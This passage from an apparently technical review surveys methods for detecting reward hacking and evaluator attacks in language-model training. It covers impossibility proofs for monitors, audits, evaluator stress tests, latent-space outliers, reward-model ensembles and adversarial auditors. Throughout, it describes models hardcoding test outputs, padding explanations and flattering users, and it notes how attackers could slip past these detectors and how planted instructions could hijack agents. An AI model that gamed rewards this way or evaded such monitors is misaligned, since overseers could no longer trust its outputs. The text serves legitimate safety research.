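A detector can also miss a shared signature. Suppose we add a third measurement, $c$, with the same kind of noise, and both failures raise its mean by 2 on top of their separate effects on $a$ and $b$. Then $c$ alone has an AUROC of 0.92 on each failure. But the best linear detector for hacking gives $a$ more weight than $c$, because hacking shifts $a$ further. This detector reaches 0.99 on hacking but only 0.78 on manipulation. Transfer experiments, which fit a detector to one failure and test it on the other, can therefore underestimate what the two have in common.

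### What the training record cannot reveal

In these examples, somebody has already sorted the runs into normal and bad. A record of the training process can't in general be used to do this sorting. Moya and colleagues prove this for the same kind of verifier as in their condition for the growth of hacking. The record contains every prompt, sampled response and verdict, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything that can be computed from these. It lacks only information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

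Let $R(x,y) = 1$ if the verifier accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c(x,y) = 1$ if the response is correct. Since the verifier accepts every correct response, $c \le R$. Many correctness labelings satisfy this condition, and the proofs compare training runs that differ only in which of these labelings is true.

Suppose the verifier accepts two patches for a bug, A and B. In one world both patches work. In another, A works but B fails on inputs that the tests don't cover. Training starts in both worlds from the same policy and uses the same random choices. At the first step, the policy receives the same prompt and writes the same patch, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. The policies therefore remain identical, and by induction so do the records at every later step. A monitor that reads only the record has the same probability of raising an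 alarm in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. This is Proposition 4.1, and it corresponds to a total variation distance of zero between the distributions of the records in the two worlds.

Proposition 4.2 covers a monitor that is given that hacks exist and must identify which accepted responses are hacks. A third world, where A fails and B works, also produces the same records as the second, where B is broken. The monitor therefore makes the same prediction about B in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. If it calls B broken with probability 30%, it errs 70% of the time in the second world and 30% of the time in the third. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

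Moya and colleagues define *selective control* as lowering the probability of hacks without lowering that of correct responses. This doesn't require identifying each hack, but they conclude in Proposition 4.3 that no controller using only the record can guarantee it. Suppose a controller reads the record and adjusts training so that A becomes less likely and B more likely. That is selective control in the third world and the opposite in the second. To succeed in both, the controller would have to lower the probability of A and also not lower it. Further verdicts from the same verifier don't remove this limit.

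The researchers illustrated the conflict in a small simulated decision problem. They penalized the size of the reward gradient, a method others have proposed to counter reward hacking, and evaluated the same training runs under two labelings that swapped correct responses and hacks. With no penalty, every recorded update was selective under the first labeling and none was under the second. With the largest penalty, none was selective under the first and fewer than 25% were under the second.

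The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy has a similar limitation. If the KL divergence from the reference is $K$, the total probability of hacks can differ from the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, which is a useful limit if the reference policy rarely hacks. But the change can go in either direction, and if training has made the policy hack less than the reference, pulling it back toward the reference increases hacking.

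Hacks and correct responses may still look different, even given these results. A and B may be very different patches, and an algorithm that groups similar responses might separate them perfectly without being able to tell which group contains the working patches. The record presumably also covers the policy's internal activations, since one can compute them from its parameters and the text. An activation probe can still succeed, but only if its developers labeled some examples or assumed something about what hacking looks like.

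The proofs by Moya and colleagues rule out a guarantee that holds for every labeling consistent with the verifier. A monitor may still do well on a particular task, because someone who knows what the task requires can exclude some labelings in advance. For example, a developer who knows that overwriting the tests never fixes a bug can exclude every labeling that counts it as a fix, and a search for overwritten tests then becomes a valid detector. The proofs also assume a fixed verifier and prompt distribution. Their assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response matters less, because dropping it adds possible labelings without removing the indistinguishable ones.

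### Do the proofs extend to manipulated inputs?

Moya and colleagues point out that research on attacks against physical control systems, such as power grids, uses the same principle, that no monitor can distinguish situations that produce identical observations. They don't analyse manipulated inputs, so we can only infer how far their proofs extend to an attacker who plants text in a model's input.

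The last two steps of the proof of Proposition 4.1 should carry over unchanged to adversarial manipulation. Identical records lead to identical alarms whatever caused the failure, so an alarm that is right in one world is wrong in the other. But the step showing that the records are identical doesn't carry over automatically, because it relies on correctness never affecting training. A planted instruction does affect what happens, and it appears in the record of what the agent read, so runs with and without it have different records.

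We can recover the argument only by comparing worlds that contain the same text but differ in who wrote it. Suppose a project file tells AI assistants to replace an outdated test file. In one world the maintainer wrote the line, and in the other an attacker did. The agent reads the same words and takes the same actions in both, so a monitor that sees only the text and the actions can't be guaranteed to distinguish an attack from an ordinary instruction. The counterpart to the swap in Proposition 4.2 is a pair of instructions, either of which could be the attacker's. A monitor with no information about who wrote them will mislabel one of them in at least one world. Selective control faces the same conflict, because it would have to make the agent less likely to obey the attacker without making it less likely to obey the maintainer.

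This limit is probably narrower than the original one, because it applies only to attacks that have a legitimate counterpart. Optimised gibberish has none in ordinary use, so a monitor designed with this in mind can rule out a harmless explanation. With an accepted hack, the monitor lacks information about whether the response is correct, whereas with a planted instruction it lacks information about whether the author had the authority to give it. A log of who edited each file would settle many cases of planted instructions, but it wouldn't help detect a patch that passes the tests but doesn't work.

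### Adding information through audits

An *audit* reveals whether one accepted response is correct. For the coding agent, a developer could run the patch on inputs the tests leave out. A fairly small number of audits can show that hacking exists. If 1% of accepted responses are hacks, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Reducing the hacks takes more than finding one. Moya and colleagues add a correction to the ordinary reward gradient $g_R$, so that the policy's parameters $\theta$ change according to

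$$\dot{\theta} = g_R - \lambda P_{\perp} \nabla p_{H_A}$$

Here $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the hacks that audits have found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The projection $P_{\perp}$ removes the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. It is there because hacks and correct responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of known hacks can also lower the probability of correct responses. In a simulated problem, the correction without the projection at first lowered both probabilities. With the projection, total acceptance initially grows as fast as it would have without the correction, and any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Hacks become rarer only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier's reward.

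The researchers tested this on their digit-replacement task, where 2.2% of the model's answers were correct after training without audits. Auditing every accepted response during training raised this to 97.2%, and auditing each accepted response with a 25% probability raised it to 95.2%.

These effects are large, but the task was easy to audit. The labels were exact, and the copyable wrong answers in the prompts probably made the hacks similar, so a quarter of the responses would have represented the rest well. Random selection also matters because, when each response has a one-in-four chance of an audit, counting each audited hack four times gives the right correction on average, though with more noise. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, hacking remained common when the set covered only a small share of the hacks.

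An audit also reveals problems only in what the auditor checks. If a planted instruction makes the agent both fix the bug and email out a password, an audit of the patch will find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to check the agent's other actions too. Training a detector only on audits of correctness would not teach it to respond to those actions.

### A second evaluator and the Evaluator Stress Test

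A second evaluator with different flaws is an easier source of information to obtain. If both evaluators accept every correct response, any response that only one of them accepts must be a hack. For responses that both accept, the impossibility proofs still apply, with the pair treated as one verifier. A second evaluator therefore helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

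Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alter a response in controlled ways and watch how the score changes. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of a response with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five with different content in the same format. Let $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ be the average fall in the judge's score after the format changes and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average fall after the content changes. The test statistic is

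$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

with a small $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The test flags the response if $G$ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 using human labels. In one of their examples, a legitimate summary loses 0.08 when its format changes and 0.15 when its content changes, so $G$ is about 0.35. A response that relied on bullet points and headers loses 0.31 and gains 0.12. The formula then gives about 1.6, although the paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1, which is true only if neither change raises the score.

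Scoring altered responses with the same judge is compatible with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which covers any further queries to the verifier, because the extra information comes from assuming that reformatting a response does not change its true quality. This assumption rules out the possibility that the original is good and the reformatted version is bad. Akter and colleagues check it with automatic measures of similarity in meaning, and human raters agreed that the reformatted text was equivalent in 87% of the cases they checked. When a format change failed the automatic checks, the test's false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

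The paper also includes a theorem that a high $G$ guarantees a gap between the judge's score and true quality, but the proof also assumes that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted version. Suppose a response's true quality is 0.9 and the judge gives it 0.8, which falls to 0.5 after a format change and 0.7 after a content change. Then $G$ is 0.75 and the test flags the response, even though the judge underrated it from the start. A high $G$ shows that the judge is sensitive to format, but not necessarily that it overrates the response.

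The researchers report results in terms of *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are really bad, and *recall*, which is another name for the true-positive rate. They tested on two collections:

| Collection | Human-labeled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agents in 15 games and simulated environments | 2,156 episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models on four tasks, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as judge | 1,200 responses | 74.2% | 78.6% |

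Neither row measures the stress test alone. The first comes from a combination of six detectors. None of them alters anything, and two use the true reward, which a monitor of a real system wouldn't have. The second comes from a combination of the stress test, a check on the validity of the model's reasoning, and a tracker for falling correlation between the judge's scores and human ones. The second row's figures are also identical to those for a single condition, summaries scored by GPT-4. For the whole collection, the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2%. Since 17.1% of the responses were gamed, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6%, and so a distance of at least 0.69 between gamed and ordinary responses in the combined detector's output.

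Removing the stress test lowered the combination's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. Simple disagreement between two judges had an F1 of 0.66. Used alone, the stress test caught 76.4% of the gaming that depended on format but only 12 to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which score well in any format. The correlation tracker, which uses human scores, caught 67 to 71% of these.

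The stress test misses many reward hacks, but it might catch some attacks. Tiwari and colleagues attached strings of connectives and formatting to wrong solutions, which raised the score without adding any mathematics. A change that removed those strings should lower the score again. This is an inference, because the human-labeled collections contain reward hacking but no outside attacker. It also applies only to attacks on an evaluator, since there may be no score to test when a planted instruction hijacks a deployed agent.

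### Measuring the gap against an exact truth

Human labels stand in for the true objective in these tests, as a larger reward model did in the over-optimisation curves. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true objective exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can work out which features caused the decision. The true reward is essentially the F1 score of the model's cited features against the features the program identifies.

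One flawed verifier, the *sufficiency proxy*, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter. An explanation that cites exactly those three gets the maximum score under both the proxy and the true reward. If it cites five others as well, its proxy score stays the same, but its precision falls to 3/8 and its true reward to about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven flawed verifiers and, as a control, against the exact reward. The model's true reward before this training was 0.731. For verifiers they ran with more than one random seed, the table gives the result from the first seed.

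| Verifier used in training | Final true reward | Features cited, start to end | Steps with no learning signal (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 | 11 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 68 |
| Recall only (no penalty for extra features) | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 75 |
| Decision only (ignores the reasons) | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |
| Random errors in 15% of feature readings | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 | 0 |
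| Outdated rules | 0.875 | 5.0 to 3.3 | 16 |
| Coarse feature categories | 0.844 | 6.2 to 4.2 | 9 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 26 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with either the sufficiency proxy or the recall-only verifier. On test cases, the sufficiency proxy's score was 0.940, while the true reward was 0.667. The decision-only verifier soon gave every response the maximum score, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. The verifier with random errors weakened the training signal but did not lead to padding, and its scores ended up below the true reward. The other three verifiers did no clear harm, because they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

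Only the padding is reward hacking in the usual sense, since the policy raised the proxy at the expense of the true reward only in that run. But random errors left the true reward almost as low as the sufficiency proxy did, and the policy cited fewer features. A detector that counted citations would catch the padding but miss the harm from random errors. So even when there is no attacker, training on a flawed verifier can make a policy worse without producing the extra citations that revealed the hacking.

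The researchers could predict most of these patterns by testing the verifiers before training. They had each verifier score prepared explanations of known quality and measured how often it preferred the worse of two, which they call its *selection error*. This was 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy and 0.504, about chance, for the decision-only verifier. The direction of the errors also mattered. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% random errors had similar selection errors (0.132 and 0.143), but only the policy trained with the recall-only verifier padded its explanations. That verifier overrated explanations, while the noisy one underrated them. This test is another way of using information about correctness, and it requires knowing the exact truth for the prepared cases.

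The amount of damage is much less certain than the pattern. The sufficiency proxy lowered true reward by 0.218 relative to the control in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with a second implementation, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They trained no model larger than about 4 billion parameters. When they applied the hacked model to real access policies, it still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest F1 score of any model tested because many of those features happened to be relevant. The average score can therefore hide a hack even when the measure of the truth is exact.

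Arunkumar and colleagues didn't test outside attackers, but an attacker could fool the sufficiency proxy by submitting an explanation that cites all ten features. A detector fitted to the hacked policy's padding would catch that explanation. The same detector would miss an attacker who fooled the decision-only verifier by stating the right decision and inventing a single short reason. If this reasoning is right, the trace depends more on which flaw is exploited than on whether the exploit came from training or an attacker.

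## Signals inside the evaluator

If the trace of an exploit depends mainly on which flaw it uses, the evaluator is a natural place to look, because it contains the flaw. Training and an attacker who targets the evaluator both have to submit text to it. Wang and colleagues describe the evaluator's score as a lossy compression, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. The evaluator's internal activations might still differ between the two. Developers more often track how far training has moved the policy, which is simpler.

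### How far the policy has moved

The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy is the KL divergence from the starting policy. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the trained policy and average the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. Besides penalising the divergence in training, they could raise an alarm when it passes a limit.

Such a limit doesn't rule out hacking, because hacking can be cheap in terms of divergence. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gamed coding tasks, for example by hardcoding the outputs that visible tests expected. The rate was 3.8% before reinforcement learning and 43.7% after training with a KL penalty. When the probability of some behaviour rises from $p$ to $q$, the divergence must be at least

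$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.77 here. Simply picking the best of five samples produces a divergence of 0.81. A policy that had made excellent solutions more common by the same amount would also have moved at least 0.77, so the number can't distinguish the two. The penalty has a cost as well. In a test of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, it lowered the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 53.8% but also lowered the helpfulness score from 79.2 to 70.1.

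For agents that take many steps, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed comparing *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps per task. The starting policy overwrites the tests on the first step in 1% of runs and the trained policy does so in 50%, but otherwise they act identically in any given situation. The KL divergence averages only 0.016 per step, which looks harmless. But the trained agent spends about half its time in projects with overwritten tests, and the total variation distance between the occupancy measures is 0.49. For a chatbot that answers once, the only situation is the prompt, so the occupancy measure adds nothing to a comparison of whole responses.

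A bound on occupancy distance does limit the damage, but the limit depends on how good the proxy was to begin with. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over what the starting policy does, and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The proxy is then $\tilde{r} = \rho\, r^{\star} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, e$, where $e$ is uncorrelated with the true reward. If the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is $\chi^2$, the average of $e$ can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A policy with average proxy reward $\tilde{J}$ therefore has an average true reward of at least

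$$\frac{\tilde{J} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 0.5 at the same $\chi^2$ guarantees only that the true gain is at least −0.125, so the policy may have become worse. Computing $\rho$ also requires some measurement of the true objective. Averages can obscure rare but disastrous behavior. An agent that spends one step in 100 emailing out a password, and otherwise works as before, moves its occupancy measure by only about 0.01.

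By definition, an outsider who submits a crafted answer to the evaluator changes neither measure, because the policy didn't write the answer. A planted instruction also leaves the policy unchanged, but the hijacked agent ends up in different situations, which changes its occupancy measure. An occupancy monitor might therefore detect both versions of the coding example, but it would probably also react whenever a developer gave the agent an unusual project.

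### Outliers in the reward model's hidden space

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with an *information bottleneck*, which was meant to stop it from relying on features irrelevant to human preferences, such as length. They then noticed that over-optimised responses tended to be outliers in its hidden space, whereas in ordinary reward models the two corresponded only weakly. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a mean and a variance for each of a set of latent numbers. The model draws a point $s$ from that distribution, and a small network computes the reward from $s$ alone. Training maximises

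$$\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The KL terms measure how far each response's latent distribution is from a standard normal one. The first part improves the ranking, while the second penalises any information about the text that the latent numbers carry. What survives should be mostly the information that predicts human preferences.

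Their detector, the *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI), compares latent points from before and after reinforcement learning. An algorithm groups the trained policy's responses into clusters $C_i$. For each cluster, one finds the centre and its distance $d_i$ to the nearest response from the starting policy. The index is then

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i \lvert C_i\rvert\, d_i$$

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the starting policy's responses lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Eight of the trained policy's ten responses form a cluster centred at (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the nearest starting response. The other two form a cluster centred at (4, 5), which is 5 away. The CSI is $8 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 5 = 14$. If all ten had been in the first cluster, the CSI would have been 5. Because the index is a sum, it doubles if the number of responses doubles, so comparisons over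 time need the same number of prompts.

In a training run against an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM used only for monitoring, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The researchers found similar jumps on 16 datasets, each coinciding with the appearance of outliers. To check that the outliers were hacks, they asked GPT-4 to label responses using a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacks were outliers. This is reasonable evidence that hacks with these symptoms show up as outliers, but a hack that GPT-4 didn't recognise would have counted as normal. The researchers also acknowledge that the CSI reacts with some delay.

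The CSI describes a batch of responses, so it can show that a policy has gone wrong without identifying which responses are responsible. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues replaced it with a measure for single responses, the Mahalanobis distance

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's latent points. Dividing by the covariance makes a departure count for more in a direction where normal responses hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 1 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second, and $\mu$ is at the origin, the point (2, 0) has a distance of 2 and the point (0, 2) a distance of 10. If the normal points follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a $p$-value. The detector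 flags responses with $p < 0.01$. In this example, (2, 0) has a $p$-value of 0.14 and passes, while (0, 2) is far over the limit. The share of responses flagged, which the researchers call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, should be about 1% for the starting policy and rise as hacking spreads.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked had much larger latent distances than other responses from the same policies. Latent distance also worked well as a training penalty. GPT-4 compared two Llama2-7B policies trained with InfoRM rewards, one with the latent penalty and one with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the latent-penalty policy in 57% of comparisons and the KL-penalty policy in 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the margin was only 30% to 24%. This suggests that latent distance tracks hacking better than KL divergence does,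 but GPT-4 both labeled the hacks and judged the comparisons.

The bottleneck probably limits which hacks are detectable. It keeps information that predicts human preferences, so if raters seldom noticed a kind of error, training does little to make the encoder represent it. The encoder could then represent a confident falsehood much like an ordinary good answer.

Crafted attacks might not set off the alarm. This is an inference from how the model works, since Miao and colleagues developed the alarm on responses from trained policies. InfoRM computes the reward from $s$ alone, so an attack succeeds only if it moves $s$ to a point with a high reward. If that point lies beyond the region of normal responses, the attack is an outlier. But an attacker may find gibberish that the encoder places among good answers, which keeps the distance small and the reward high. An attacker with access to the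 latent space could search for such text deliberately. A single crafted response would also hardly affect the CSI, which depends on clusters, so only the later measure is suitable for checking individual submissions.

### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to score the same response with several reward models and take the standard deviation of their scores. The models differ in their training data or only in their random seeds. Ideally, they agree on familiar responses, where the training data determines the score, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

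Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They score a piece of gibberish 4.0, −1.0 and 0.0, and the standard deviation of 2.6 triggers an alarm. Now suppose human raters tended to prefer flattery, so all three models learned to add 1.5 points for it. They score a flattering but otherwise identical answer 3.5, 3.7 and 3.3. All three overrate it by the same amount, so the standard deviation is still 0.2 and the alarm isn't triggered.

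Suppose model $i$ gives the score $R_i = r^{\star} + b + e_i$, where $r^{\star}$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all the models, and $e_i$ is an error particular to model $i$. The difference between two models' scores is $e_1 - e_2$, so $b$ cancels. Adding more models trained on the same preferences doesn't help, and averaging their scores reduces the individual errors but leaves $b$ unchanged. Earlier studies cited by Bukharin and colleagues found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it, as one would expect if hacks exploit both kinds of error.

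Reward models can also disagree strongly about a response that isn't very bad. Adv-RM, the two-model attack by Bukharin and colleagues, gives a low score from the second reward model at least eight times as much weight as a high score from the target. When the researchers weighted both models equally, so that the attacker maximised the difference between their scores, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. Many of the responses with a large difference were therefore not very bad. Both models may have given some of them high scores, with one score much higher than the other.

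Bukharin and colleagues have measured how crafted attacks affect this signal, disagreement between reward models. Among Adv-RM's responses, the correlation between disagreement and low quality is partly circular, because the attacker's objective was to produce disagreement. A test of whether the attacks transfer is more informative. Attacks on one large reward model had only weak effects on others, and attacks on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer between them at all. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron used a different, in-house model as its second scorer, so its objective did not guarantee that it would fail against the 340-billion-parameter one. A second reward model would probably catch an outsider who can query only one. An outsider who can query the whole ensemble could search for text that all its members overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their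 method would miss such responses.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues train a detector on the reward model's activations. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), trains two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The *Hacker* is a language model that learns to get high scores. The *Auditor* is a small neural network that takes the activations $h$ from the reward model's second-to-last layer and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine.

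The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Preferred responses from the human preference data, checked against measures of task performance, serve as genuine ones. The Hacker supplies the exploits, but some of its high-scoring responses may be good, so the researchers select among them with a score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ measures excess reward. It is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and it is zero if the Hacker's response scores lower than the preferred one. $C$ measures direction. It is the cosine of the angle between $u$, the unit vector from the rejected response's activations to the preferred one's, and $\Delta h$, the vector from the rejected response's activations to the Hacker's.

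Suppose an activation has just two numbers, the first reflecting correctness and the second flattery, and the reward is their sum. The rejected response is at (0, 0) with reward 0, and the preferred one is at (2, 0) with reward 2, so $u = (1, 0)$. The Hacker then tries four responses.

| Hacker's response | $\Delta h$ | Reward | $C$ | $G$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More correct | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
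| More correct and flattering | (3, 4) | 7 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Only flattering | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mildly flattering | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The purely flattering response has the highest $S$, although the mixed one has a higher reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the score fails if the preference data is flawed. For example, if the human rater had chosen a response at (0, 2) because it was flattering, $u$ would be (0, 1), and the purely flattering response would have $C = 1$ and $S = 0$. $S$ also requires a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, so it can only be used to choose training examples, while the Auditor does the detecting.

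The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus $0.5 \log A$, with a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. A response that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, and one it rates 1% likely loses 2.3. In the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it updates only while the recent average of $A$ is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is succeeding. A store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits that evaded the Auditor keeps it from forgetting them.

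In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward multiplied by $A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. The formula works only for positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward would make an exploit more attractive.

The researchers compared this with several of the other approaches on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the share of coding problems the model solved on its first attempt, judged by tests it hadn't seen.

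| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
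| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA nearly removed the sycophancy that reinforcement learning had added, without making the policy worse at coding. It also cut code gaming by two thirds, to 18.4%, though that is still almost five times the starting model's rate. ARA clearly outperformed retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's responses, so the Auditor contributed something beyond the data. The researchers attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to the shared biases of its two reward models.

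It is harder to say how well the Auditor detects individual exploits. On 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, its average $A$ was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. The reward model's averages were 0.91 and 0.89. For sycophancy, the paper reports a false-positive rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 8.6%. A detector with those error rates has an AUROC of at least $0.932 \times 0.914$, or 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82. The figures must come from different sets of cases, perhaps because the error rates cover only high-scoring responses.

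The Auditor may also partly learn to recognise the Hacker's style, because all the exploits in its training data come from the Hacker and all the genuine responses come from the preference data. An Auditor trained on the Hacker's responses without selection already had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.82 with selection by $S$. The drop in hacking in the second stage is stronger evidence, because a different policy wrote those responses. To check whether the Auditor had merely learned the direction $u$, the researchers built a test set in which genuine responses pointed away from $u$ and exploits pointed along it. The average AUROC fell only to 0.79.

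### Transfer between kinds of hacking

Beigi and colleagues also trained the Hacker and the Auditor on one kind of hacking and tested them on others, including length bias, in which the policy pads its answers. The Hacker's behaviour spread to kinds of hacking it had not been trained on. Training it only to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

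Detection transferred less evenly. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length bias, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 to 0.84 that Auditors reached on the kind of hacking they were trained on. When code gaming was either the training or the test category in a transfer, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than guessing.

When the researchers used these Auditors in training, one trained on sycophancy reduced the average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length bias reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The Auditor trained on sycophancy also reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, which the researchers consider weaker but meaningful transfer. The KL penalty in ARA's second stage could explain all of that last reduction, because in the main experiments a KL penalty alone brought code gaming down to 47.9% on Llama-2-7B,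 apparently the model used here. With the KL penalty alone, sycophancy was still 57.6% and the average length was 271 tokens, so the Auditors seem to have helped with those.

An Auditor trained on all three kinds of reward hacking reduced each nearly as much as a specialised one did, but it could have done so by learning a separate signature for each. Training on a single kind is a better test of whether they share a signature, and a detector trained on sycophancy hardly recognises code gaming, even though both are reward hacking and it uses the same reward model. There is therefore little reason to expect it to recognise an unfamiliar attack from outside.

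The Hacker closely resembles an outside attacker on the evaluator, since it searches for overrated responses while evading a detector. The Auditor fitted to it then suppressed hacking by an ordinary policy, which is evidence that a detector can carry over from crafted attacks to reward hacking when both exploit the same flaws in readable text. The evidence is limited because the Hacker's training differed from ordinary training mainly in the evasion term, and the researchers tested only attackers they had trained. Attacks made of token strings or optimised gibberish would produce activations unlike any in the Auditor's training data, so its output for them is hard to predict.

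The excess reward $G$ might catch some of those attacks. An Auditor whose exploits were selected by $G$ alone had an average AUROC of 0.78. Among the high-scoring code responses that the researchers plotted, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine, so a high score alone was suspicious. For sycophancy the split was 74 to 32, which would mean many more false alarms. Nearly all the optimised gibberish scored above GPT-5's answers, and an alarm for implausibly high scores would have caught much of it. But an attacker can avoid that alarm by stopping at the score of an ordinary good answer, while a training algorithm keeps pushing the score up.

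### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

All these reward models see only the text of a response. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, add information from the policy. They found that the policy's hidden states (its internal activations as it processes a response) were more similar for two responses with the same human preference label than for two with different labels. The gap was largest in the deeper layers.

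Their method, R2M, passes the last layer's hidden states to the reward model through an attention module, which combines them with the reward model's own summary of the text. Early in training, the score depends almost entirely on that summary, and the weight of the hidden states then grows. After each policy update, R2M retrains the attention module and the final scoring layer so that the reward model keeps up with the changing policy. Adding R2M to a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the win rate on the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%.

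Huang and colleagues present R2M as a way to reduce over-optimisation, not to detect it, and its training labels would be a poor basis for a detector. For each prompt, R2M treats the response that the reward model scored highest as preferred to the one it scored lowest. If the policy has found a response that the reward model overrates, that response becomes the preferred example, and the update reinforces the mistake. An additional loss term pushes the scores within each group further apart, which makes the reward model more confident without adding information about quality. The update could also reinforce an outside attacker's text if it entered the training batch with a high score. The hidden states may well contain a trace of hacking, but finding it would require labels that don't come from the reward model.

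## Signals in the acting model's activations

Developers can use independent labels to train an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the acting model's internal activations. The probe still works after deployment, when no evaluator is running.

A model computes its activations from its parameters and the text it is processing. Reward hacking changes the parameters and a planted instruction changes the text, so either can shift the activations, possibly in the same direction.

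### How a probe works

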